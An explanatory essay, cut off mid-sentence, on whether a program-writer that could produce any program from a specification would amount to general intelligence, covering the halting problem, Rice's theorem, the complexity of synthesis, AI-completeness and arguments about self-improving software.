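# Does the ability to write any program from a specification amount to general intelligence?

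## The claim, step by step

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a computer program from a description of what it should do. Computer scientists have pursued it since the 1950s, and it is the basis for a seemingly simple argument about artificial intelligence. For every task that a computer can do, some program does it. So a system that could write any program from a description could do all of those tasks, and would therefore already be a general intelligence, meaning that it could solve, or learn to solve, problems across the range that people can, including unfamiliar ones. The name *program-writer* for this hypothetical system leaves open whether it is intelligent.

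### Programs and specifications

A program is a finite list of instructions that a computer carries out on some input to produce an output. A specification describes what the program must do, and need not describe how. For example, two different programs can meet the same specification for sorting a list of numbers. One goes through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. The other splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results.

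Someone who wanted a sorting program could write that specification as a formula. Call the input list $x$ and the output list $y$, and let $n$ be the length of $y$:

$$y \text{ is a rearrangement of } x, \quad \text{and} \quad y_i \le y_{i+1} \text{ for every } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n-1.$$

Both halves are necessary. Without the first, a program that answered every list with a row of zeros would pass.

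The same person could give examples instead. *Learning functional programs with function invention and reuse* (2020) gives a case in which [3,2,1] should become [1,2,3] and [5,4] should become [4,5]. A program that sorts the list fits both examples, but so does one that reverses it. Adding a negative example, that [1,3,2] should *not* become [2,3,1], rules out the reversing program.

One could also just write "put these numbers in order, smallest first". This is the shortest version, but the reader has to know without being told that a number that appears twice should still appear twice afterwards. *Natural Language-Guided Programming* (2021) places logical formulas at the formal, unambiguous end of a range of specifications, and examples and natural language at the informal, ambiguous end.

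Program synthesis starts from any of these. Gulwani, Polozov and Singh (2017), in the survey *Program Synthesis*, explain that a compiler translates code in which a programmer has already fixed every step, whereas a synthesizer typically searches through possible programs for one that fits the constraints. Kant (2018), in *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis*, distinguishes systems that output a program people can read from systems that only answer inputs as if they had a program inside, which Kant calls program induction. The program-writer is the first kind of system. To see the difference, suppose Bob sees the pairs (3, 9), (5, 25) and (9, 81), and then answers 100 when Alice asks about 10. Alice cannot be sure that he has the squaring rule rather than a close approximation until he states the rule.

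Program synthesis also covers more than problems like the sorting example. The MIT course notes *Introduction to Program Synthesis* treat machine learning as a special case of it. The standard problem in machine learning is to find a function that closely matches a set of data.

### One machine for every program

The argument also depends on the now familiar fact that a computer can take on a new task by running a different program. To give the British Colossus (1944) or the American ENIAC (1945) a new task, engineers had to re-route cables by hand and set switches, as Copeland and Proudfoot recount in *Alan Turing*. The idea of changing the program instead goes back to the "universal computing machine" that Alan Turing described in 1936, a single machine that reads a coded description of any other computing machine, together with that machine's input, and then does step by step what the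 other machine would have done.

A machine is computationally universal if it can run every program any computer can run, given enough time and memory. An ordinary laptop is universal, up to the limits of its memory. The same machine can therefore play chess or do the payroll, depending on which program it runs, and general behaviour becomes a matter of having the right program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Alan Turing*, Turing contended that a properly programmed computer could rival the brain.

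But this kind of universality is common. Phones have it, and nobody considers them generally intelligent, because a phone does nothing new until somebody supplies a new program. At present people supply the programs, increasingly with the help of AI systems. The program-writer would take over that job entirely. It would be universal in a different sense, because it could find every program, whereas a phone can only run them. Turing's work established that universal machines are possible, but it did not show that a universal program-writer is possible.

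### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Every task a computer can do is one that some program does.
2. The program-writer can write any program from its specification.
3. So, by writing programs and running them, the program-writer can do any task a computer can do, once someone has specified the task.
4. Whatever can do that is a general intelligence.

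The conclusion is that the program-writer is a general intelligence.

Łukasz Kaiser made nearly the same argument in a chapter of *Artificial General Intelligence*, a collection edited by Goertzel and Pennachin (2007). Kaiser starts from the idea that intelligence is best seen when someone knows the goal but must find a method. In program synthesis, the goal is the specification and the method is the program. Kaiser then claims that any method of solving a problem can be written as a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer), and that first-order logic can express the requirements on a solution. Kaiser's example is again sorting, this time with cards. Many machines take in cards and return them in a mixed order, but a formula can require the right order, and another formula can rank one sorting machine above another because it needs fewer steps. The remaining task is to search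 for a machine that satisfies the formula. Kaiser writes that a good enough search procedure "can then be used as an artificial general intelligence".

Kaiser's version of premise 1 is stronger than the one above because it covers whatever procedure operates in the human brain as well as what computers do. It rests on the Church-Turing thesis. *The Church-Turing Thesis*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the common formulation that a Turing machine can carry out every *effective* computation, roughly every procedure a person could follow by rote with pencil and paper. According to the entry, writers on the philosophy of mind often misunderstand it. The thesis does not settle whether everything a brain does is an effective computation. Premise 1 as stated above avoids that question by covering only what computers can do. But if people can do something that no computer can,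 the program-writer cannot do it either.

Premise 3 follows from premises 1 and 2 if the program-writer has a universal machine to run its programs on. Premises 3 and 4 then lead to the conclusion. The argument is therefore valid, so any objection has to concern its wording, which can be questioned in four places.

One problem is the word "any" in premise 2. Read literally, it includes specifications that no program could meet, such as a request for a list both longer and shorter than the input. The obvious fix is to consider only realizable specifications, those that at least one program satisfies. Even so, Gulwani and colleagues note that program synthesis in its most general form is undecidable, meaning that no procedure settles every case. Kaiser accepts this and limits the claim to problems that have a solution and a proof that the solution is correct.

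People can also narrow "any program" to a smaller set of programs without noticing. In *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021) designed a language whose programs are networks of ready-made blocks. These programs can find and play a video, save search results to a file, show a dashboard for industrial equipment or steer a drone. But loops and recursion (a program calling itself) are difficult to use in the language. A system could master it and look broadly capable, yet still be far from able to write any program we might specify.

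The supply of specifications is easier to overlook because premise 3 mentions it only in the clause "once someone has specified the task". Sorting is easy to specify. Specification is harder for some tasks of the machine that Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970, which would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics and tell a joke, as Scientific American recalls in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. Greasing a car takes a body, so premise 1 covers it only where a computer controls a suitable robot. A joke is only text, but nobody has a formula for what is funny, and the request "tell a joke that this audience will like" leaves all the knowledge of audiences to the program-writer. Gulwani and colleagues observe that users often find formal specifications as complex as the program itself, and often do not know the full scope of what they want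 until they start working with a programmer or a synthesizer. Kaiser proposes to write the relevant past knowledge into the formula, but a person or a system would still have to write it.

The argument also works only if "can" has the same meaning throughout, including how much time and memory it allows. Kaiser's simplest procedure tries all machines and all proofs in order of length until a proof fits, and Kaiser concedes that the wait would be very long even on the best computers. Gulwani and colleagues report that a leading technique in 2017 for finding shorter versions of existing code could explore a space of $10^{79}$ programs, while discovering an expert's implementation of MD5, a standard routine for computing a digital fingerprint of a file, would have meant exploring $10^{5943}$. If "can" means "would get there eventually", premise 2 is fairly easy to grant for solvable problems,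 but premise 4 is hard to believe. If it means "can in a reasonable time", premise 4 becomes much more plausible, but premise 2 becomes a very large assumption.

The last place is the step from doing tasks to being intelligent, which is a question for philosophy rather than computer science. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing thought it absurd to settle whether machines can think by surveying how people use the words. He replaced that question with one about an imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human being. Premise 4 similarly judges a system by what it can do. A sceptic can still ask whose ability it is. Kant imagines a complete synthesis system that runs a program to prove or disprove a mathematical statement, and remarks that most people would call this very creative work. People will disagree about whether to credit the program-writer, the program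 it wrote, or whoever thought of asking for a theorem-prover.

### What "general intelligence" means in premise 4

Legg and Hutter (2007) begin *Universal Intelligence* by admitting that "nobody really knows what intelligence is". People use "*general* intelligence" in at least three senses, and premise 4 is a different claim in each.

General intelligence most commonly means breadth of performance. OpenAI's charter, which Scientific American quotes, defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The breadth need not be total. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports on a paper whose lead author, Chen, points out that no individual human can solve every problem either. Chen concludes that current language models are generally intelligent insofar as individual people are. On this meaning, premise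 4 is close to true by definition, because a system that can do everything a computer can do has more breadth than the definition requires. But OpenAI's definition also requires autonomy, so a program-writer that does nothing until someone gives it a specification might not qualify.

On another view, generality is the ability to learn. Goertzel and Pennachin's loose definition includes the capacity to learn to solve problems that a system did not know about when it was created. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued similarly in December 2025 against the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who had dismissed the notion of general intelligence. As The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialize to some degree, but held that a general one could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory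 and data. If writing a program for a new task counts as learning the task, premise 4 looks good on Hassabis's version. Premises 1 to 3 contain nothing about efficiency, so premise 4 looks weaker on François Chollet's definition, which measures how efficiently a system gains new skills from given prior knowledge and experience.

In a third sense, generality is the ability to explain. The physicist David Deutsch uses the term "universal explainer" for a being that can create an explanation of anything that can be explained. Premise 4 then holds only if anything that could write every program would have to create explanations. Doing well on a test would not be enough to show the ability to explain. In *Creative Blocks*, Deutsch remarks that developers could already program a computer to pass the mirror test for self-awareness.

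Some researchers reject all of these. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist, in machines or in people, because different problems call for different abilities and some of those abilities conflict. Young children, for instance, learn quickly but plan poorly. If she is right, premise 4 is false no matter how good the program-writer becomes.

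### Who disputes which premise

People who think that a program-writer must be generally intelligent accept the whole argument, but they restrict "any" to specifications that some program can satisfy. They tend to support the argument by pointing to requests in ordinary language, because nobody could meet all such requests without knowing a great deal about the world. Results in the theory of computation count against premise 2 if it is read literally.

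Deutsch rejects premise 4 because he holds that doing tasks to order is not the same as creating explanations. Those who side with Chollet also reject it, but because a system could cover every task by exhaustive search, trying all candidate programs, and show no intelligence in doing so. The remaining position is that a narrow synthesis tool would be enough, meaning a system that writes programs well within some class but has no broad competence outside it. Its defenders can grant much of premise 2 for the programs that people actually want. They dispute the clause about specifications in premise 3, arguing that the people who decide what to ask for, and state it precisely enough, do the part of the work that requires general intelligence.

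## Which programs no system can write

Taken literally, premise 2 is false because some specifications can't be met by any program. Some of these are contradictory, but others are clear and consistent. The best-known example of the second kind is the specification for a program that determines whether any given program will finish.

### The halting problem

A program halts if it eventually finishes, and otherwise it runs forever. Suppose a programmer wants a tool that reads the text of any program and answers "yes" if the program halts and "no" if it doesn't. This specification is precise, because every program either halts or doesn't, but no program can give the right answer every time.

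In a letter to *The Computer Journal* headed "An impossible program", the computer scientist Christopher Strachey (1965) recalled that Turing had once explained the proof to him in a railway carriage, and that he had promptly forgotten it. The version he worked out for himself is only a few steps long:

1. Suppose that somebody has written the tool, and call it T.
2. Build a new program, P, which starts by running T on P's own text. (A program can obtain its own text. Programs that print themselves are a standard exercise.)
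3. If T answers "yes", P goes into an endless loop. If T answers "no", P stops at once.
4. So P runs forever if T predicts that it will halt, and halts if T predicts that it will not. T is wrong about P in both cases.

This works against any candidate for T, so no such tool exists. Correcting T's answer about P does not help, because one can build a new P from the corrected T.

Running the program does not always settle whether it halts. If it halts, we will eventually see that, but if it is still running after a year, we have learned very little. *CWM* (2025), a report on a language model for code, points out that nobody can observe in finite time that a program never halts, or feasibly run a program on every input to check that it always halts.

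The proof allows for a tool that is wrong about some P but right about nearly every program that people write. Verification tools have already shown that certain routines in Windows device drivers always finish. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) tests language models on C programs from a software verification competition, and a model that predicts a program will never finish also has to supply a machine-readable witness as proof.

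In principle, we could determine whether a program halts on a real computer, because real computers have limited memory. A machine with finitely many possible states must eventually halt or return to an earlier state, so we could watch it until one of those happened. This makes no practical difference, because a memory of only a million bits has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible states, a number of about 300,000 digits.

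### Checking a finished program

The program-writer can't avoid this problem by guessing at programs and checking each guess against the specification, because checking runs into the same problem. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do. Rice's theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "if", which are easy to check.

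To see why the theorem holds, suppose Alice has a checker that can always tell whether a program computes squares. Bob wants to know whether some program A halts. He writes a new program that takes a number $n$, runs A, throws away the result and then returns $n^2$. Bob's program computes squares if A halts, and never returns anything if A runs forever. So Alice's checker would tell Bob whether A halts, and by Strachey's proof no program can do that in every case. The same argument works for sorting or payroll, so no checker can always tell whether an arbitrary program meets an arbitrary specification.

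This limits a program-writer less than it seems to, because a checker must handle any program it is given, while a program-writer can choose what to write. For instance, it could write only programs that come with a proof of correctness.

### How hard it is to tell whether a solution exists

A program-writer that cannot meet every specification might at least be able to recognise the hopeless ones and turn them down. Kim (2024), in *Program Synthesis is $\Sigma_3^0$-Complete*, worked out exactly how hard that is. Researchers usually state a synthesis problem like this:

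$$\exists f \in G.\ \forall x \in D.\ \phi(f(x), x)$$

In words, the grammar $G$ contains a program $f$ such that the condition $\phi$ holds of $f(x)$ and $x$ for every input $x$ in the domain $D$. The grammar is the set of rules that determines which programs are candidates. For sorting, $\phi$ would be the two-part formula about rearrangement and order. Kim's main result uses a small programming language that can still express every computation, and conditions that a computer can always check for one given input and output. It also lets the condition refer to the text of $f$, so a specification can, for example, limit the program's length.

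Kim places the problem in the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts questions by the quantifiers ("there is" and "for all") needed to state them. Only quantifiers that range over infinitely many things count, and neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind count as one. A question that can be stated with $n$ alternating quantifiers is in the class $\Sigma_n^0$ if the first is "there is" and in $\Pi_n^0$ if the first is "for all".

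A program halts if *there is* a finite run of it that ends, so whether it halts is a $\Sigma_1^0$ question. Such questions are semidecidable, meaning that some procedure always outputs "yes" when the answer is yes but may run forever when the answer is no. A program is correct on every input if *for all* inputs *there is* a finite run that ends in an acceptable output, so whether it is correct is a $\Pi_2^0$ question.

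The synthesis formula has two explicit quantifiers and a third implicit in $f(x)$, because the program has to finish before it has any output. The full question is whether *there is* a program such that *for all* inputs *there is* a finite run that ends in an acceptable output, which puts it in $\Sigma_3^0$. Kim then proves that it is $\Sigma_3^0$-complete, which means that every other question in the class can be translated into a question about synthesis. The synthesis question therefore cannot be stated with fewer quantifiers.

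Logicians already knew that it is this hard to decide whether a given program $g$ halts on all but finitely many inputs. Kim's proof translates this question into a specification for a program that prints part of its own text, which we can read as a number $N$, and produces a completed run of $g$ on every input larger than $N$. There are infinitely many self-printing programs, so $N$ can be as large as we like. A program that meets the specification therefore exists exactly when $g$ fails to halt on only finitely many inputs.

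Suppose we had an oracle for verification, a device that instantly determines whether a given program meets a given specification. We could use it to check all programs in order of size. We would eventually find a solution if one existed, so the problem would become semidecidable. If none existed, the search would never end. Kim's theorem implies that even with the oracle, no algorithm can reject every unrealizable specification in a finite number of steps.

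Kim also classifies easier versions of the problem, and the reason is always that a quantifier drops out.

| Question | Quantifiers | Complete for |
|---|---|---|
| Does any program meet the condition on these finitely many inputs? | there is a program with finished runs | $\Sigma_1^0$ |
| Does any loop-free program meet it on all inputs? | there is a program, for all inputs | $\Sigma_2^0$ |
| Does any program meet it on all inputs? | there is a program, for all inputs, there is a run | $\Sigma_3^0$ |

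Loop-free programs always finish, so there is no need to check whether a run ends. If the specification consists of finitely many examples, the condition only has to hold for each of those inputs. A system can then search for a program whose runs on those inputs all finish and meet the condition, and it will eventually find one if one exists. The problem is still undecidable in general because candidate programs with loops may never halt.

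A program can pass a finite set of examples without solving the problem. Kim describes a tiny language in which a program can set $x$ to a fixed number and can test whether $y$ equals a fixed number, but cannot copy one variable to another. The task is to make $x$ equal to $y$. For any finite set of test values, a program of the form "if $y$ is 3, set $x$ to 3; if $y$ is 8, set $x$ to 8" works, but it fails when $y$ is larger than every number written in it. A common method of synthesis finds an input on which the current program fails, adds it to the examples and tries again. Here it would continue forever, even if it could always find a failing input, without ever establishing that the language contains no solution.

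### Finding a solution that is known to exist

If premise 2 covers only realizable specifications, the program-writer does not have to recognise specifications that no program can satisfy. Whether this restriction is enough depends on what a specification may contain.

Suppose that the specification restricts only the inputs and outputs, that a computer can check whether any given pair satisfies it, and that any program may be a solution. Kim shows that deciding whether a solution exists is then only $\Pi_2^0$-complete, because one simple program works whenever any program does. It tries every output in turn, tests each against the specification and returns the first that passes. To sort a list, for example, it would go through lists until it found a sorted rearrangement of the input. So whether a solution exists is still undecidable, but when we know that one exists, writing it is trivial,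 because we only have to put the specification into the search program.

The resulting sorting program would be too slow to use. Even if it tried only rearrangements of its input, a list of 20 different numbers has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ of them.

If specifications may also restrict the program's text, the premise still fails when we limit them to realizable ones. This follows from Kim's theorem, which shows that realizability is a complete three-quantifier question. If some program-writer returned a correct program whenever one existed, a specification would be realizable exactly when the program-writer returned a program and that program was correct. Whether it returns a program is a halting question, with one quantifier, and whether the program is correct is a verification question, with two. Together they need only two quantifiers, so realizability would also need only two, which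 its completeness rules out. So no algorithm can meet every realizable specification of this kind, even with unlimited time.

The system lacks a way to check candidates. If a procedure always correctly determines whether a candidate is a solution, then trying the candidates in order will find a solution whenever one exists.

### A problem that an algorithm solves completely

Synthesis can be solved for some kinds of specification. The logician Alonzo Church posed the problem of taking a requirement in a suitable logic and either finding a circuit that satisfies it or determining that none exists. Drucker and Rabinovich (2025), in *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems*, note that Church's wording was general enough to include systems with infinitely many states. Büchi and Landweber solved the problem for a narrower logic in 1969, and most later work has followed them.

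In their version, a machine receives a 0 or 1 at each moment, forever, and must output a 0 or 1 before seeing the next input. The specification is a formula in a logic that can refer to moments, sets of moments and the order of moments. For instance, it could require that every 1 in the input is eventually followed by a 1 in the output, as when a pedestrian presses a button and must eventually get a green light. A machine can easily do that, but no machine can make each output equal the *next* input, because it would have to see the future.

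Büchi and Landweber's algorithm tells these cases apart for every formula in the logic, and constructs a machine whenever there is one. Drucker and Rabinovich break the proof into four steps:

1. Turn the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the input and output streams together and determines whether they satisfy the formula.
2. Turn the automaton into a game in which one player chooses the inputs and the other the outputs. The output player wins if the endless sequence of moves satisfies the formula.
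3. Work out who can force a win, and how.
4. If the output player can, turn the winning strategy into a machine.

The algorithm can always solve the game because the game has finitely many positions. If the input player can force a win, no machine meets the specification, and the algorithm reports this. Kim's theorem shows that no algorithm can always report when a specification is impossible to meet for programs in general, even with a verification oracle.

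Rabinovich (2007) explains in *The Church Synthesis Problem with Parameters* that if anything can satisfy one of these specifications, a finite-state machine can too, so extra memory does not make more of them solvable. Drucker and Rabinovich extend the method to some systems with infinitely many states. But a machine with a fixed amount of memory cannot sort lists of arbitrary length, so solving Church's problem is far from being able to write any program. Church's problem does show that the difficulty of synthesis depends on the languages used for specifications and programs. Synthesis tools that restrict the grammar exploit this.

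### Whether people can do better

If people could do what these theorems rule out, even the best program-writer would lack an ability that human programmers have. But people can't write a program that solves the halting problem either. Strachey's proof shows that no program meets the specification, and it makes no assumption about who or what wrote T.

People might still be able to recognise which specifications no program can meet, or whether a given program halts, in cases where any particular algorithm fails. Turing considered a similar objection to thinking machines in 1950. Any machine that answers questions must get some of them wrong or leave them unanswered, and a person who knows how the machine works can sometimes see the right answer. Turing replied that critics had asserted "without any sort of proof" that the human intellect has no such limits. He also pointed out that a person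 who outdoes one machine has not outdone all machines at once, since a different machine might answer the question that defeated the first.

I see no reason in these results to think that programmers are exempt from the limits on algorithms. Programmers have no general method for telling whether programs halt, and they ship programs with bugs that make them hang. If everything that goes on in a programmer's brain is computable, the same limits apply to programmers. They might not apply if some of it is uncomputable, but someone would have to show that, and the theorems do not. The theorems refute the literal claim that a system could write any program, but they give us no way to distinguish people from tools.

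### The claim that remains

It would therefore be unfair to require the program-writer to do what no programmer can. A more reasonable version of premise 2 is the following:

*Given any realizable specification whose solutions can be checked, the program-writer can write a program that meets it, within a budget like that of skilled people.*

"Checked" means that there is a workable way to tell whether a candidate is acceptable, such as a proof, a set of tests or the judgement of the person who asked. This excludes some realizable specifications, such as one for a program that prints the right answer to a yes-or-no question that mathematicians have not settled. Either a one-line program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" meets the specification, but nobody can tell which until somebody settles the question.

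The budget covers the time and computing power needed to write the program, check it and run it. It also makes testing simpler, because a program that has not finished by the deadline fails, whether or not it would have halted later. Without a budget, a system could satisfy the claim by trying every possible program whenever a reliable check existed. The budget requires the system to find within weeks or months what a skilled team could find in that time, and the program has to run fast enough to be useful.

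## The case that writing any program requires general intelligence

Even with premise 2 limited to checkable specifications and a human-sized budget, defenders of the case still have to show that a system that can write programs must be generally intelligent. They give three separate arguments. The first is that we can restate every task as a programming task. The second is that every trade uses software, so whoever writes it has to understand every trade. The third is that a system that can write programs could write a system that is better at programming, or one that is generally intelligent.

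### Every task as a programming task

Someone who wants a task T done, such as translating a letter from Polish, can ask the program-writer for a program that does T and run the result. If this works for every T, writing programs is at least as hard as anything else a computer can do. Computer scientists call turning one problem into another in this way a *reduction*. AI researchers call a task *AI-complete* if it is thought to be solvable only by a system that could solve every task requiring intelligence.

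In *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, Roman Yampolskiy credits Fanya Montalvo with coining the term "AI-complete" in the 1980s. He also quotes the 1991 edition of the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, whose examples of AI-complete problems are seeing and understanding language as well as a person does.

Montalvo's model was NP-completeness. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, so that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. For example, suppose a school has to fit its exams into three sessions so that no pupil has two exams at once. It is easy to check a timetable but it may be hard to find one. We can translate the problem into logic by letting $x_{e,s}$ mean that exam $e$ takes place in session $s$. For every exam $e$ we write

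$$x_{e,1} \lor x_{e,2} \lor x_{e,3}$$

and for every session $s$ and every two exams $e$ and $f$ that share a pupil we write

$$\lnot (x_{e,s} \land x_{f,s}).$$

The first formula requires each exam to be in some session, and the second requires clashing exams to be in different sessions. A timetable exists exactly when some choice of true and false for the $x$'s makes all the formulas true. So a fast method for satisfying formulas would also give a fast method for making timetables. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP has a polynomial-time translation into it. Richard Karp showed in 1972 that 21 well-known problems are NP-complete.

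The limit on how much computation the translation can use is essential. Without it, a translator could determine whether a timetable exists and then write the formula "true" if it does and "false" if it doesn't. Every problem in NP would then reduce to the trivial problem of telling "true" from "false", because the translator would already have solved the original problem.

To apply the idea to AI, researchers needed a way to identify the problems that require intelligence. Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, proposed a model of computation in which the computer can query a person. In different versions of the model, the person takes time to answer, is right only with some probability, or does better when paid. One can then classify a problem by how much of the work the person does and how much the machine does.

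Yampolskiy imagines a Human Oracle, a function that can compute whatever any human mind can. An AI problem is one the oracle can solve. An AI problem is AI-complete if every AI problem reduces to it in polynomial time. A problem is AI-hard if some AI-complete problem reduces to it, whether or not people can solve it.

His first AI-complete problem is Turing's imitation game. The examiner may ask anything, so the test can include any problem that people can solve. Chess does not qualify because a chess position holds too little information to encode an arbitrary question.

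Yampolskiy then defines Programming as the problem of turning a description in natural language into source code that meets all its explicit and implicit requirements. The reduction goes as follows:

1. The examiner in the imitation game makes some statement S.
2. Ask for a program that responds to S as an average person would, and attach the transcript so far.
3. Run the program and send its output to the examiner.
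4. Repeat until the game ends.

Anything that solves Programming can therefore pass the Turing Test, so Programming is AI-hard. Yampolskiy does not claim that it is AI-complete, because some programming requests, such as "Write a program to pass Turing Test", may be beyond people.

The programs in this reduction can be very simple. A human programmer could read S, think of a reply and write one line of code that prints it. The request therefore fits easily within the budget of the amended premise 2, but nearly all the intelligence goes into the reply rather than the programming. By the same reasoning, writing letters on request is AI-hard, since someone can ask for a letter that contains the reply. Programming is so hard on Yampolskiy's definition because people may ask for anything they like in ordinary words.

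### The cost of the translation

An obvious objection is that the translation may take a lot of effort. If the program-writer accepts only logical formulas, somebody has to write a formula for "a reply that an average person might give", which could be most of the work of building a machine that converses. The translator would then be solving most of the problem, like the one who solves the timetable before writing "true".

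The same difficulty affects a suggestion by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. In *AI-completeness*, McCarthy (2007) thought the concept of AI-completeness worthwhile, although nobody had yet proved any problem AI-complete. He suggested one candidate, the problem of deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic is valid, meaning true under every interpretation of its symbols. A machine that could do this, and also find an example whenever a sentence claims one exists, would solve any problem people can formulate in first-order logic. McCarthy conceded that validity is undecidable. But even if we had such a machine, we would still have to formulate each problem in logic, and nobody knows how to do that for "write a speech that will comfort this family".

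Defenders can reply that the program-writer should take requests in ordinary language. Translating a task into a request then only requires putting "write a program that" in front of a description of the task, and the program-writer has to understand the description. I think this reply works, but only for a program-writer that accepts the kind of request people make to each other. It does not show that a system that turns formulas into code has to be generally intelligent.

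### What a hospital's programmer has to know

The argument from knowledge starts with such ordinary requests. Suppose a ward manager asks for a program that makes the monthly rota for the nurses. Part of this is easy to state formally. Let $x_{n,d,s}$ be 1 if nurse $n$ works shift $s$ on day $d$, and 0 otherwise, and let $r_{d,s}$ be the number of nurses that the shift needs. Then the rota should satisfy

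$$\sum_n x_{n,d,s} \ge r_{d,s}, \qquad \sum_s x_{n,d,s} \le 1, \qquad x_{n,d,\text{night}} + x_{n,d+1,\text{early}} \le 1.$$

These conditions require that every shift has enough nurses, nobody works two shifts on one day, and nobody starts an early shift straight after a night shift. An ordinary constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying such conditions, can often produce the rota, though people don't consider constraint solvers generally intelligent.

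But a rota can satisfy all three conditions and still leave three newly qualified nurses alone at night, or give one nurse every weekend. The ward manager may have left these things out because everyone on the ward knows them. Nurses also fall ill, so the program should be able to repair a rota without upsetting everyone's plans for the month. Whether the Christmas shifts are fair depends on who worked last Christmas. And $r_{d,s}$ depends on how ill the patients are, so the programmer has to find out how nurses judge that. The next customer might be a shipping company or a tax office, and the programmer would have to learn about ports or tax law instead.

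In a simpler example from Yampolskiy, students writing a tic-tac-toe program realise without being told that it should move in less than a minute. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reports a more general claim by Lou Steinberg, who was trying to explain why research on automatic programming had faded after the early 1980s. Steinberg thought that if a specification is much simpler than the program, understanding it requires arbitrary knowledge of the real world.

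Steinberg's claim is too strong as it stands. The specification "Find a prime factor of this number" is much shorter than a fast factoring program, and understanding it takes a little arithmetic and no knowledge of the world. But the claim fits hospital programs much better. Either somebody writes out the ward's rules in detail, or the program-writer has to know or discover them.

Nick Bostrom makes a related argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) when he discusses "tool AI", the proposal to build AI systems that work like ordinary software and have no goals of their own. Some people hope that extending ordinary software to more and more tasks would make general intelligence unnecessary. Bostrom replies that the tasks are too many and too varied for programmers to write special-purpose software for all of them. Even if they could, some tasks would change and new ones would appear before they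 finished. Software that learned new tasks by itself would avoid this problem, but it would have to learn, reason and plan across many fields, which is what Bostrom means by general intelligence.

Bostrom then singles out software development as especially relevant because automating it would be very useful but could also let a system improve itself rapidly. So he does not argue directly that a system that can write any program must understand every trade. Such a system would weaken the first part of his argument, because special-purpose software for each new task becomes practical if a machine can easily write it on demand. But the system would then have to cope with the variety and novelty of the tasks, so Bostrom could say that it must itself have general intelligence.

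The best objection to the argument from knowledge is that human programmers don't understand every trade either, so they ask people who do. A company that makes hospital software can hire nurses as advisers, and a program-writer could ask the ward manager or look up the regulations. The program-writer would then need only technique, because the customers would supply the knowledge.

But it takes some knowledge to ask good questions. A programmer who asks "who may be in charge at night?" must already suspect that a ward needs somebody in charge. They must also understand the answer well enough to turn it into code, and notice when it contradicts an earlier one. A system that could do this for any trade would be learning as wide a range of new fields as people can, which is close to the definition of general intelligence in premise 4. The reply fails if the hospital employs analysts who write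 down every rule, because the programmer then needs no knowledge of nursing.

### Asking for a better program-writer

The argument from self-application relies on the fact that a program-writer is itself a program, and so is any general intelligence that runs on a computer. If the program-writer can write any program, we could ask it to write a better program-writer or a general intelligence.

AI researchers have studied systems that write parts of themselves under the name of self-programming. Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues (2012), in *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence*, define it as a process that takes a goal and a set of available actions and composes the actions into a program for reaching the goal. The designers provide the principles, but the system decides the details while it runs, on the basis of its own experience. They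 distinguish three levels:

| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| One | Compose programs from its fixed set of basic actions |
| Two | Also create new basic actions |
| Three | Also change the principles by which it does both |

Thórisson and colleagues do not count automatic programming from a specification as self-programming. They argue that the specification already contains everything the resulting system will do, so producing the code resembles compiling. This excludes a program that writes its own successor from a complete specification. They also warn that a system able to rewrite itself is not necessarily better off. Without good principles to guide the rewriting, it may do worse than an ordinary program because it has more ways to go wrong.

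Even a program that improves itself may soon reach a limit. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, considers a program that makes other programs faster and applies it to its own code. Each new version does the same job as the last, only faster. The first pass might speed it up by 20% and the second by 3%, and after a few more passes it could get no faster.

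Hall asks whether there is a level of learning ability above which a system can improve itself without limit, a threshold similar to computational universality. Hall distinguishes this from the ability to build an equal. People may eventually build an AI as capable as themselves, and that AI could build another, but this could continue forever without any AI being better than the first.

There is some evidence against such a threshold. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build an AI with the abilities of a chimpanzee. Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko came closer than most to the open-ended learning that researchers wanted, but then stopped making progress. Hall nevertheless thinks that the threshold exists, and suggests that the average person may be just below it. Hall's main reason is that the scientific community keeps learning, with no obvious upper limit, even though individual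 scientists have limited memories and die. Science shows that a community can keep improving its knowledge for centuries, which is weaker than showing that it can do so without limit.

The program-writer would have to recognise an improvement, which is difficult. Yampolskiy asks how to compare two systems when one is better at chess and the other at poker, and notes that testing for intelligence above one's own level is an unsolved problem. He also mentions a possibility raised by the philosopher David Chalmers, that the abilities we want to increase may not improve along with the ability to design better software. If so, successive program-writers might keep getting better at writing programs without getting better at anything else.

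The amended premise 2 does not support the direct request for a general intelligence. There may be no workable way to check whether a new system is more intelligent than the program-writer, and no team has written a general intelligence from scratch within weeks or months. On Deutsch's view, nobody could even specify one yet. The request therefore relies on the literal premise 2, which is false.

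### Building a machine and having its powers

Even if the program-writer could write a general intelligence, that would not prove that it was one itself. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not have beaten him themselves.

The mathematician John von Neumann described a machine that makes the point more sharply. His universal constructor, which he worked on in the 1940s, reads a coded description of any machine and builds that machine from a supply of parts. It can even build itself. Write $\phi(X)$ for the description of a machine $X$. The complete system has three components:

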